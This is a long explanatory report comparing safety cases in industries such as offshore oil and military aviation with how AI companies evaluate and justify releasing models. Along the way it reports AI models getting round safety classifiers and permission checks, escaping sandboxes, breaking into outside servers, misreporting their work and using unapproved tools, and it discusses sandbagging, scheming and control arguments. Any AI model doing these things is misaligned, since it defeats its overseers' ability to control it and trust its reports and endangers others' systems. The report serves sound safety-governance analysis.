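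The new regulations took effect in May 1993. From 30 November 1995, more than seven years after the disaster, it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. An operator had to show that it had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to the lowest level that was "reasonably practicable". It could refuse a safety measure only if it proved that the cost was out of proportion to the risk. The test therefore includes harm to workers even when the company would not have to pay for it.

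The regulator also had to expand. According to Barrell, the government planned to increase funding for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95. The new offshore division had about 100 staff in April 1991 and 226 a year later, and was aiming for about 400.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives unusually detailed figures on what such a mandate costs. It estimated that the industry would spend £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995, near the bottom of HSE's forecast range. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006, mostly from preventing ordinary accidents rather than another Piper Alpha. By 1995, companies could identify only small financial savings.

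HSE also compared the risks on 13 installations before and after the improvements planned in their safety cases. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These figures are estimates from the operators' own safety cases rather than accident counts. HSE was also evaluating its own regulations, and it acknowledged that other influences had probably contributed. Of the 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, while ten of the other twelve mostly credited the Cullen Report.

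Managers generally supported the regulations but complained about paperwork. One manager had to write separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Drilling companies doubted that rules written in response to a fire on a large production platform made sense for them.

In the evaluation, three of the large oil companies also said they had applied a safety case approach worldwide, including where local law didn't require it. Some companies adopted the whole system, while others used the essential elements in less detail. These companies had already paid to learn the method in Britain, so their experience suggests that a mandate in one country can help a practice spread to others. It is weaker evidence of whether they would have adopted the practice without any mandate.

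Real accident data are harder to interpret. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* (Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp) analyses oil and gas leaks on British installations from 1995 to 2011. After allowing for location, water depth and the age and type of installation, it finds that leaks fell by about 3% a year. But it has no data from before the safety case rules, so it can't compare the trends under the old and new systems. The timing of the fall also makes the rules' effect harder to judge. When each year is estimated separately, leaks stay within 8% of the 1995 level until 2004, and the large reduction comes between 2005 and 2010. The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, which doesn't fit the downward trend in the rest of the data. Leaks clearly became less common over the period, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

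### The Nimrod safety case

Requiring a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it to look for danger. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel that had escaped during air-to-air refuelling reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

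Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led that review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The actual safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a tick-box exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, which should have warned anyone reading the document to find out what might go wrong.

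*Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) described similar problems in the wider military system, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little involvement of the people who operated the equipment. Audits checked only whether the process had been followed. Haddon-Cave had earlier recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for risks instead of assuming the equipment was safe.

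The offshore system had a stronger safeguard against such assumptions. By March 1995, HSE inspectors had raised 13 problems that operators had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. The ministry that operated the Nimrod, by contrast, both commissioned and accepted the aircraft's safety case. The people checking the work had little to gain from bad news, a problem similar to the one Anderson found with evaluators paid by the seller. Two examples can't prove that an outside regulator makes the difference, but they suggest that requiring a safety case does little unless someone is able and willing to reject it.

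### Safety cases or prescriptive rules

Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of relying on safety cases (*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, 2011). After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, many people wanted the United States to adopt them for offshore drilling. In a 2014 mailing-list message, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson explains why she prefers prescriptive rules, which tell companies what to do based on past experience.

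She argues that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers are prone to the same bias. Reviewers would also have to understand every kind of argument a company might submit, and regulators would need enough reviewers. Britain had about one offshore inspector for each installation, Norway had about 100 people overseeing 105 installations, and the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She adds that some American companies supported safety cases because they hoped to escape existing procedures and save money.

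In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson replies that Leveson gives too much weight to the Nimrod and too little to the role of the regulator. He accepts that bias is a danger, but says Britain and Australia deal with it by having regulators challenge each safety case rigorously. He also rejects her claim that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, which he says is unsubstantiated. Wilkinson helped to develop the offshore regimes in both countries, so he knows them well and has a stake in their reputation.

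They agree that a safety case needs a capable reviewer, and disagree mainly about how often one will be available. With its 60 inspectors, the United States would have needed each one to review safety cases for about 58 installations, which would probably have produced more documents like the Nimrod's. That is a good argument against adopting the system without funding it, but a weaker one against adopting it with the staffing that Britain and Norway had.

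Leveson's best evidence for prescription comes from civil aviation and SUBSAFE, the American navy's submarine safety programme, both of which have excellent records without using safety cases. Wilkinson answers that the navy runs a small number of similar submarines, whereas offshore installations differ greatly in design and have many owners. Fixed rules work best when past failures are a good guide to future ones, and following them proves safety only if someone has good reason to believe they are sufficient. The Boeing 737 MAX had gone through aviation's prescriptive process, but its fatal fault was in the requirements.

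There is no good evidence comparing safety cases with prescriptive rules. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) research safety cases themselves, but in *Safety Cases* they call the evidence for the method's value poor. They say the same of most safety activities, so the lack of evidence doesn't favour prescription. A company is unlikely to pay to assure the same system fully by both methods, and major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of accident rates to settle the matter. *The cost benefit hurdle for safety case regulation* argues that strict cost-benefit analysis of safety case rules is impossible and that governments have to justify them in other ways.

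Regulators often combine the two approaches. Cullen recommended goals for most matters and detailed rules for some. ISO 26262 likewise prescribes activities and requires a safety case (Hobbs, 2015, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*). A developer then has to follow the accumulated rules and explain why they are enough for the particular product.

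## Evaluations at AI companies

Leading AI companies grade new models by the harm they could do, much as safety standards grade software. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests itself and decides what the results mean. These evaluations are now a routine part of releasing a model, so they are the first good test of whether the barriers to adopting safety practices in software recur at AI companies.

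### How Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users only. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with the model describes the tests in more than 200 pages.

The steps are clearest in the work on biological weapons, for which Anthropic's safety framework sets two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use it in place of a world-leading specialist.

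A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it knows the answers. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the model's full performance, a practice they call elicitation. For the tests that refusals would distort most, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of its model from earlier in training, without the usual safeguards. This version still refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks, but Anthropic judged that share too small to change its conclusions.

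The model did well on most of the automated tests for the lower threshold. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen it scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions that include images it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past gene synthesis companies' screening, meeting every criterion for only one of ten viruses.

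Anthropic also had specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence use the model to develop attack scenarios and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, so a small panel's ratings may depend a lot on who is on it.

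In another exercise, five teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

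Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 might have crossed the lower threshold and treated it as if it had. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the higher threshold, because testers had seen few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It then released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, including programs called classifiers that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

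### Cost and the supply of evaluators

Automated tests cost these companies little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million tokens (word fragments) that the newer model writes. At that price, a test in which the model wrote 100 million tokens would cost $4,000, plus the charge for the text it read.

Human trials take more labor, though often far less than a proof. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. If all nine participants in the crop exercise worked the full 16 hours, they spent a total of 144 hours, less than one person-month, not counting the time needed to design the exercise and grade the plans.

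Some human trials are much larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is more direct evidence about danger than a written test, because anyone making a biological weapon would have to do laboratory work. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. The results also came out in February 2026 and cover models from the middle of 2025, so they can't settle what a novice could do with Mythos 5.1. Time may be a bigger obstacle to such trials than money, because the results would arrive too late for a company deciding whether to release a model next month.

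To save resources, Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. That seems sensible as long as cheaper tests can identify those models.

The cost of formal methods is mostly the cost of doing the work. Acting on an evaluation's result may cost more than running the evaluation, because a company that cancels a release gives up the income from a model it has already paid to train. Low testing costs therefore make evaluations easy to run but do little to ensure that companies act on the results.

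Lack of skills is a smaller barrier than it was for formal methods, because AI companies employ many people who can run an automated test. Experts in fields such as virology are scarcer, and Anthropic got some of its biological tests from outside organisations, including SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics. In one RNA design test, it compared the model with 57 people whom Dyno had evaluated since 2018, or roughly seven a year. A company could not assemble a new human comparison of that quality in the weeks before a release.

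Independent evaluators are also in demand. METR reviewed Anthropic's models in June, September and November 2026, and OpenAI brought it in to investigate a security incident that summer. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. A shortage of independent evaluators may limit how many developers can get a serious outside review, but it hasn't stopped the leading companies from testing.

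### New models and worn-out tests

Keeping evaluations up to date is a heavier burden. In 2026 Anthropic published system cards for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July. It released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. This incomplete list covers six rounds of testing in about seven months. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 for catastrophic risks even though it was less capable than models the company already had.

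Evaluators have to retest so much because training can change a model's behaviour in several directions at once. Mythos 5.1, for example, was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept users' unverifiable claims to be authorised, but less likely to ignore explicit constraints. An engineer who changes one line of a program can usually keep the proofs about unrelated parts, but an evaluator can't assume that an earlier result about honesty still holds. However, rerunning an automated test takes much less work than repairing a proof.

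Replacing a saturated test, one that has become too easy for the models, is harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said that doing so by testing alone would require developing more hard tasks. A company can take reassurance from a test of dangerous abilities only while models fail it. Once they pass, the company has to find a harder test, rely on safeguards or argue from other evidence.

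A precise test can also lose its value if it turns out to measure the wrong thing, which is another instance of the specification bottleneck. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell. The automatic grader can reject designs that might work and accept others that would never produce a functioning virus.

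Researchers who publish tests for others to use have less reason to maintain them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts or tasks with a scoring method. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that AI companies would soon train on any prompt he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. Another had meant to maintain his but dropped the plan because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it. The other three had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

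### What a test score predicts

In the same interviews, participants in industry said that they needed safety evaluations for important decisions but didn't use published benchmarks to make those decisions. They relied instead on records of how people used the product, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. One interviewee thought companies often publicised benchmarks for PR, and another worried that good scores could give developers "a false sense" of safety.

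Li and colleagues interviewed only five people, found mainly through their own contacts and social media, so the sample can't represent the field. The interviewees had also worked on subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health, where experts often disagree about what counts as harm. One developer needed several rounds of discussion and labelling because even psychiatrists struggled to agree. It is easier to check whether a model can write a working cyberattack, so the study is weaker evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities.

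Rare behaviour is difficult to test for in any field. When Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught it working around safety classifiers or permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. If a model does something once in 10,000 responses on average, a test of 1,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of catching it. A tester would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance. A model that gives a million responses a day would still do it about 100 times daily. Evaluators can improve their odds by creating situations in which misbehaviour is more likely, but then they learn less about how often it will happen in ordinary use.

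Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how this changes models' behaviour.

Evaluations find real problems. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. It had also recently raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Much as with formal methods, there is good evidence that evaluations expose faults but hardly any on how much they reduce the chance of a serious failure, which is the Δp in the adoption rule.

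### Time, access and independence

A company that wants to release quickly has an incentive to give testers little time. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. In June it had relied more on its own tests. If harder tests aren't ready in time, outside evaluators may have to rely even more on what the developer tells them.

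The next review left more time to act. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, but it had tested an early version. Bringing in evaluators sooner gives a company longer to respond to their findings, but the model it releases may differ more from the one they tested.

METR did both reviews without pay, so it avoids the conflict of interest that Anderson found at commercial laboratories. It still needs Anthropic's permission to test the next model. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summaries, though METR approved the final text. Editing lets the company remove secrets and correct errors, but readers can't tell whether it made other changes. In November METR published a wider assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, so reviewers' access can increase as well as decrease.

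Outside evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, and at OpenAI this led to a public dispute in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

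Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. METR was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

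These accounts don't establish who is right. AI companies have legitimate secrets, and a well-meaning researcher can mishandle them. But if Korbak's account is accurate, an employee lost his job over how he dealt with an outside evaluator. Unless OpenAI makes clear what its staff may share, the safest course for other employees is to tell evaluators less. Reviews can then become less informative even if evaluators keep the same formal access.

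### Results that changed a release

OpenAI fired AI safety researchers in the week before 9 October, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. At about the same time, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The shelving is the clearest example so far of a binding evaluation.

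*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the model only days or weeks before launch, even though it was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

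Both faults, misreporting work and using services nobody approved, would also have annoyed paying customers. The test results therefore pointed to losses for OpenAI as well as external harm, which gave the company a commercial reason to act on them. Stopping a release would be harder if the model served its customers perfectly but made it easier for a few of them to build a weapon. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they would do so when most of the harm would fall on others.

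Shelving a release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally. According to Ray, Jain told reporters that development had to be safe inside the company too. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff begin using a model widely.

Anthropic's safeguards are a milder example of binding adoption, but they protect outsiders more directly. Because evaluation showed that Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than earlier models, the company released it with a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. Those restrictions make the product less useful to some customers in order to protect other people's computers.

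Another result from the same model had less effect. In a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk from manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but a company that can decide after a bad result that the test was unreliable isn't bound by it the way an aircraft manufacturer is bound by certification. It could bind itself more firmly by deciding in advance which results would count and how it would respond.

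Who makes the decision also matters. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

Evaluations have therefore reached the performed level at the leading companies. They are sometimes binding, though mostly at the company's discretion. This is not true of the whole industry, since the institute's reviewers failed four of the nine companies on risk assessment.

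### Why evaluations spread faster than formal methods

Like the lighter software practices, evaluations require little change in how people work. A company can test a model without first writing a complete specification of safe behaviour or changing how it trains the next model. Each test is also useful on its own, so a company can check whether a model can correctly explain how to grow a virus without also checking whether it makes deceptive claims about finished work.

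AI companies also have commercial reasons to build much of what safety evaluations require. They measure their models' abilities to guide training and attract customers, and many dangerous abilities are also useful. Anthropic's system card reports the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as a risk, but the company also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in customers' code. A high score can therefore be evidence of danger and also help sell the product. Few software companies, by contrast, could attract customers with a proof of correctness that those customers had no way of judging.

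External pressure probably helped too, since Anthropic cites Californian and European law among the reasons for its compliance procedures. But these laws don't explain why companies adopted evaluations more readily than other safety work. A more likely reason is that adding a test costs little.

Comparing evaluations with formal methods also makes AI companies look more diligent than they are. An evaluation is closer to an ordinary software test, because it shows how a model behaved in the cases that someone tried. Software companies also adopted testing widely, but most never went on to use formal proofs. The quick spread of evaluations therefore fits the software record and gives little reason to expect that AI companies will be as quick to adopt practices that require a full safety argument or an understanding of how a model works.

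## Safety cases at AI companies

Someone has to explain why an evaluation result shows that a model is safe enough to release. In a safety case, the developer writes that explanation down so that other people can check each step. Anthropic now publishes long documents that come close to this. Reviewers have accepted some of the reasoning in these documents and rejected some, but nobody outside the company has the power to turn a document down.

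### An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's higher biological threshold. As an example, the table arranges some of Anthropic's test results as a short safety case. The results are from the system card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

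| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Mythos 5.2 can't replace the leading specialist a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. |
| Sub-claim A: the risk | Rare expertise is what such a team lacks, so the model is dangerous in this way only if it can supply that expertise. |
| Sub-claim B: the test | A model with that expertise would help people produce feasible, original plans in a comparable but harmless exercise. |
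| Sub-claim C: the result | People using Mythos 5.2 did not produce such plans. |
| Evidence for C | No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research of little relevance and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. |

If all three sub-claims are true, the top claim follows, but each needs its own support. Experts on weapons programmes would have to defend sub-claim A, while the test results are directly relevant only to C.

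Some results point the other way, and an honest safety case would include them. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic can reasonably argue that saving a scientist three weeks is different from supplying a leading specialist's judgement, but that argument is not a measurement.

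The largest gap is in sub-claim B. A real weapons team would have far longer than 16 hours. Participants also had trouble with the software around the model, so the same model might do better with better tools. The model might also have deliberately underperformed in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The quoted results don't include a score that would have defeated the top claim. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's judgement but wants to know what higher score would have changed it.

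An inability argument also stops working once models become capable enough. Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help someone make a known weapon, so for that risk it has to argue that its safeguards would stop an attacker. Researchers have sketched other arguments for risks from the model itself. The developer can try to show that its safeguards would hold even if the model worked against the company (a control argument), or that the model wouldn't try to get past them (a trustworthiness argument).

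### Promises, risk reports and outside reviews

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have published sketches of safety cases, which show what a case might look like but don't prove that any particular product is safe.

Anthropic has gone further and written such arguments for models in use. In the first, a 2025 pilot report, it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report, including an unredacted one, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

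Anthropic has since added a chapter on risk reports to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

The fullest example so far is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without being noticed. Much of the rest depends on this claim. Anthropic has seen no serious sabotage, but that is good evidence that there has been none only if the models can't hide it. If they can, the evidence is weak, and several later claims become weaker too. Anthropic makes this dependence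 visible, which is one of the main benefits of writing a safety case.

Another claim is that the company has identified enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic lists eight, including sabotage of safety research, poisoned training data for future models and a model copying itself to outside computers. It defends this claim in only about two pages, although most of the remaining argument would not cover a danger missing from the list.

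METR has reviewed several of these reports, sometimes critically. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

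A similar disagreement arose in November over Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace, so the conclusion may depend on a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

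The terms of review have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the review of automated research, METR saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything.

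Government access has also depended on the company. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of a model's pre-release testing for the first time. The system card for Mythos 5.2 again had a section on the institute's tests.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in allowing an outside assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. The companies supplied evidence, but METR wrote the assessment, so the companies did not make their own case that the agents were safe.

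Anthropic has not needed outside approval to release its models. The 2025 pilot covered models that Anthropic had already deployed. The August 2026 report covered Mythos 5, which had been available since June, and METR's reviews of it appeared in October and November. Anthropic also describes a review before it uses a model internally, so similar arguments may affect its own decisions. But since the reforms that followed Piper Alpha, offshore operators in Britain have needed an accepted safety case before they can run an installation. Anthropic's risk reports adopt the form of a safety case, but the company decides whether they are binding.

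*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the greater transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself. GovAI hoped other developers would copy the reports but worried they would instead use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What safety engineers find missing

Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to develop safety cases for older industries, compare AI companies' methods with the way engineers assure a system such as an autopilot. They describe eight steps:

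1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the crew.
2. State what the system must do in that environment.
3. Look for hazards, meaning circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements that limit what the system may do and how often it may fail.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the safety requirements.
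8. Put the results together in an assurance case.

A general-purpose AI model makes almost everything on this list difficult. The developer can't describe the environment properly because customers will use the model in hospitals, banks and products that don't exist yet. That makes the hazards and safety requirements hard to identify too. Verification is difficult because nobody understands in enough detail how a trained model produces its behaviour.

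Bloomfield and Rushby think AI companies define the system too narrowly. Whether a model causes harm also depends on its users, the software around it and how the company distributes updates. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. They would also include slower harms, such as unemployment and large amounts of mediocre information. Including these is less convincing, because a company couldn't finish a safety case that had to predict the future of the labour market. The argument for including software, staff and procedures that the company controls is much stronger.

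Bloomfield and Rushby also object to how companies reduce risk. When engineers can't fully trust a component, they add another that can catch its failures, such as a simple, well-tested guard that blocks dangerous commands. Bloomfield and Rushby found that in the frameworks they examined in 2024, companies mostly tested the model and then adjusted the same model, and they compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The criticism applies less now, since Anthropic's August report describes monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code that models write, and the company screens conversations with separate classifiers.

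The complaint about weak theory still holds. An engineer who has tested a steel beam with a ten-tonne load can use mechanics to predict how it will behave under five tonnes. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a model that behaved well on 10,000 test prompts will behave on the next million. Sub-claim B in the example has this weakness because it relies on judgement, rather than theory, to connect a test to the real world.

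Feakins and colleagues point to a published example that cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. They also criticise definitions of harm that begin at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under such a definition, a model with the wrong goal might not count as a hazard until the expected damage is enormous. Safety engineers instead record the fault first and then estimate its likelihood and severity.

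The paper's main proposal is to collect evidence throughout development. For biological weapons, a developer would examine what the model could learn from its training data, train it to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards where this training fails, and record the risk that remains. A named person would then accept that risk or pay to reduce it further. However, the paper's example is a partly unfinished diagram, and it does not apply the proposal to a real model.

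Evidence from development may also be less useful for AI than for aircraft. A jet engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade will respond to a bird strike, but a developer who removes virology papers from the training data still has to test whether the model learned virology from something else. Safety cases for AI will therefore rely more on testing than safety engineers are used to. Development records can still reveal problems that tests miss, such as training that rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes.

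### A hazard analysis trial

One way to judge whether the engineers' methods suit AI is to try one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that AI companies' frameworks mentioned workshops, discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method of finding hazards. STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, is one such method, and Leveson, the critic of safety cases, co-wrote its handbook.

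The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, the analyst then asks whether harm could result from omitting it, doing it wrongly, doing it at the wrong time or continuing it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why those errors might happen.

Suppose a security team can shut down an AI agent that seems to be leaking company secrets. The team might do nothing, shut down an agent that isn't leaking anything, act too late or keep the agent switched off for too long. It might act too late because managers want an urgent project finished and the security staff have no authority to overrule them, a problem that no test of the model would reveal.

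Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company, and found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. But the sketch was not meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it was not a demanding test of STPA. Mylius also followed up only one of 18 hazards, did not analyse any company's real system, and did not compare the results with those of experts given the same time and no special method. The trial shows that STPA can be applied to an AI system, but not that it finds more dangers than other approaches.

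A first attempt would probably cost little, and an AI company could easily afford it. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. Much of the analysis should also apply to the next model, since a new model may work with the same monitors, staff and shutdown procedures.

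### Can companies make strong safety cases in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of making such a case if, within four years, one of them builds AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually any work a person can do remotely. The company would have to show that its lifetime risk of causing an existential catastrophe was below about 0.25%. The argument has five premises.

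1. The company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable states, and it probably can't do that within four years without crippling its own work.
2. It would have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, and current methods can't do so.
3. Safeguards around a model that might be scheming probably won't reduce the remaining risk enough.
4. Earlier AI systems won't speed up safety research enough to close the gap.
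5. A company that fails to make the case will continue anyway.

The numbers behind the second premise show how demanding the standard is. If all the evidence about a model looked favourable, Greenblatt could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that it is scheming to about 3%. The company would still need to cut that risk by a factor of 12 to reach 0.25%. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 40% chance that safeguards can't provide even a tenfold reduction without burdening the company more than it could bear.

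For the fourth premise, Greenblatt imagines one year with AI that makes research three times as fast and another with AI that makes it ten times as fast. If practical difficulties halve the benefit, the company gains about six extra years of research. But five of those years come from the faster AI, which might sabotage the work and would need its own safety case.

Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote one of the first papers on safety cases for AI, is more hopeful. He thinks developers could become more than 90% confident that even a superintelligent system was safe. They would start with a model they had good reason to trust, ask it to help build and check a slightly more capable one, and repeat. But errors add up over the steps. If each of ten steps is 99% reliable, the whole chain is only about 90% reliable. Meeting Greenblatt's standard over ten steps would require a failure rate of no more than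 about 0.025% per step.

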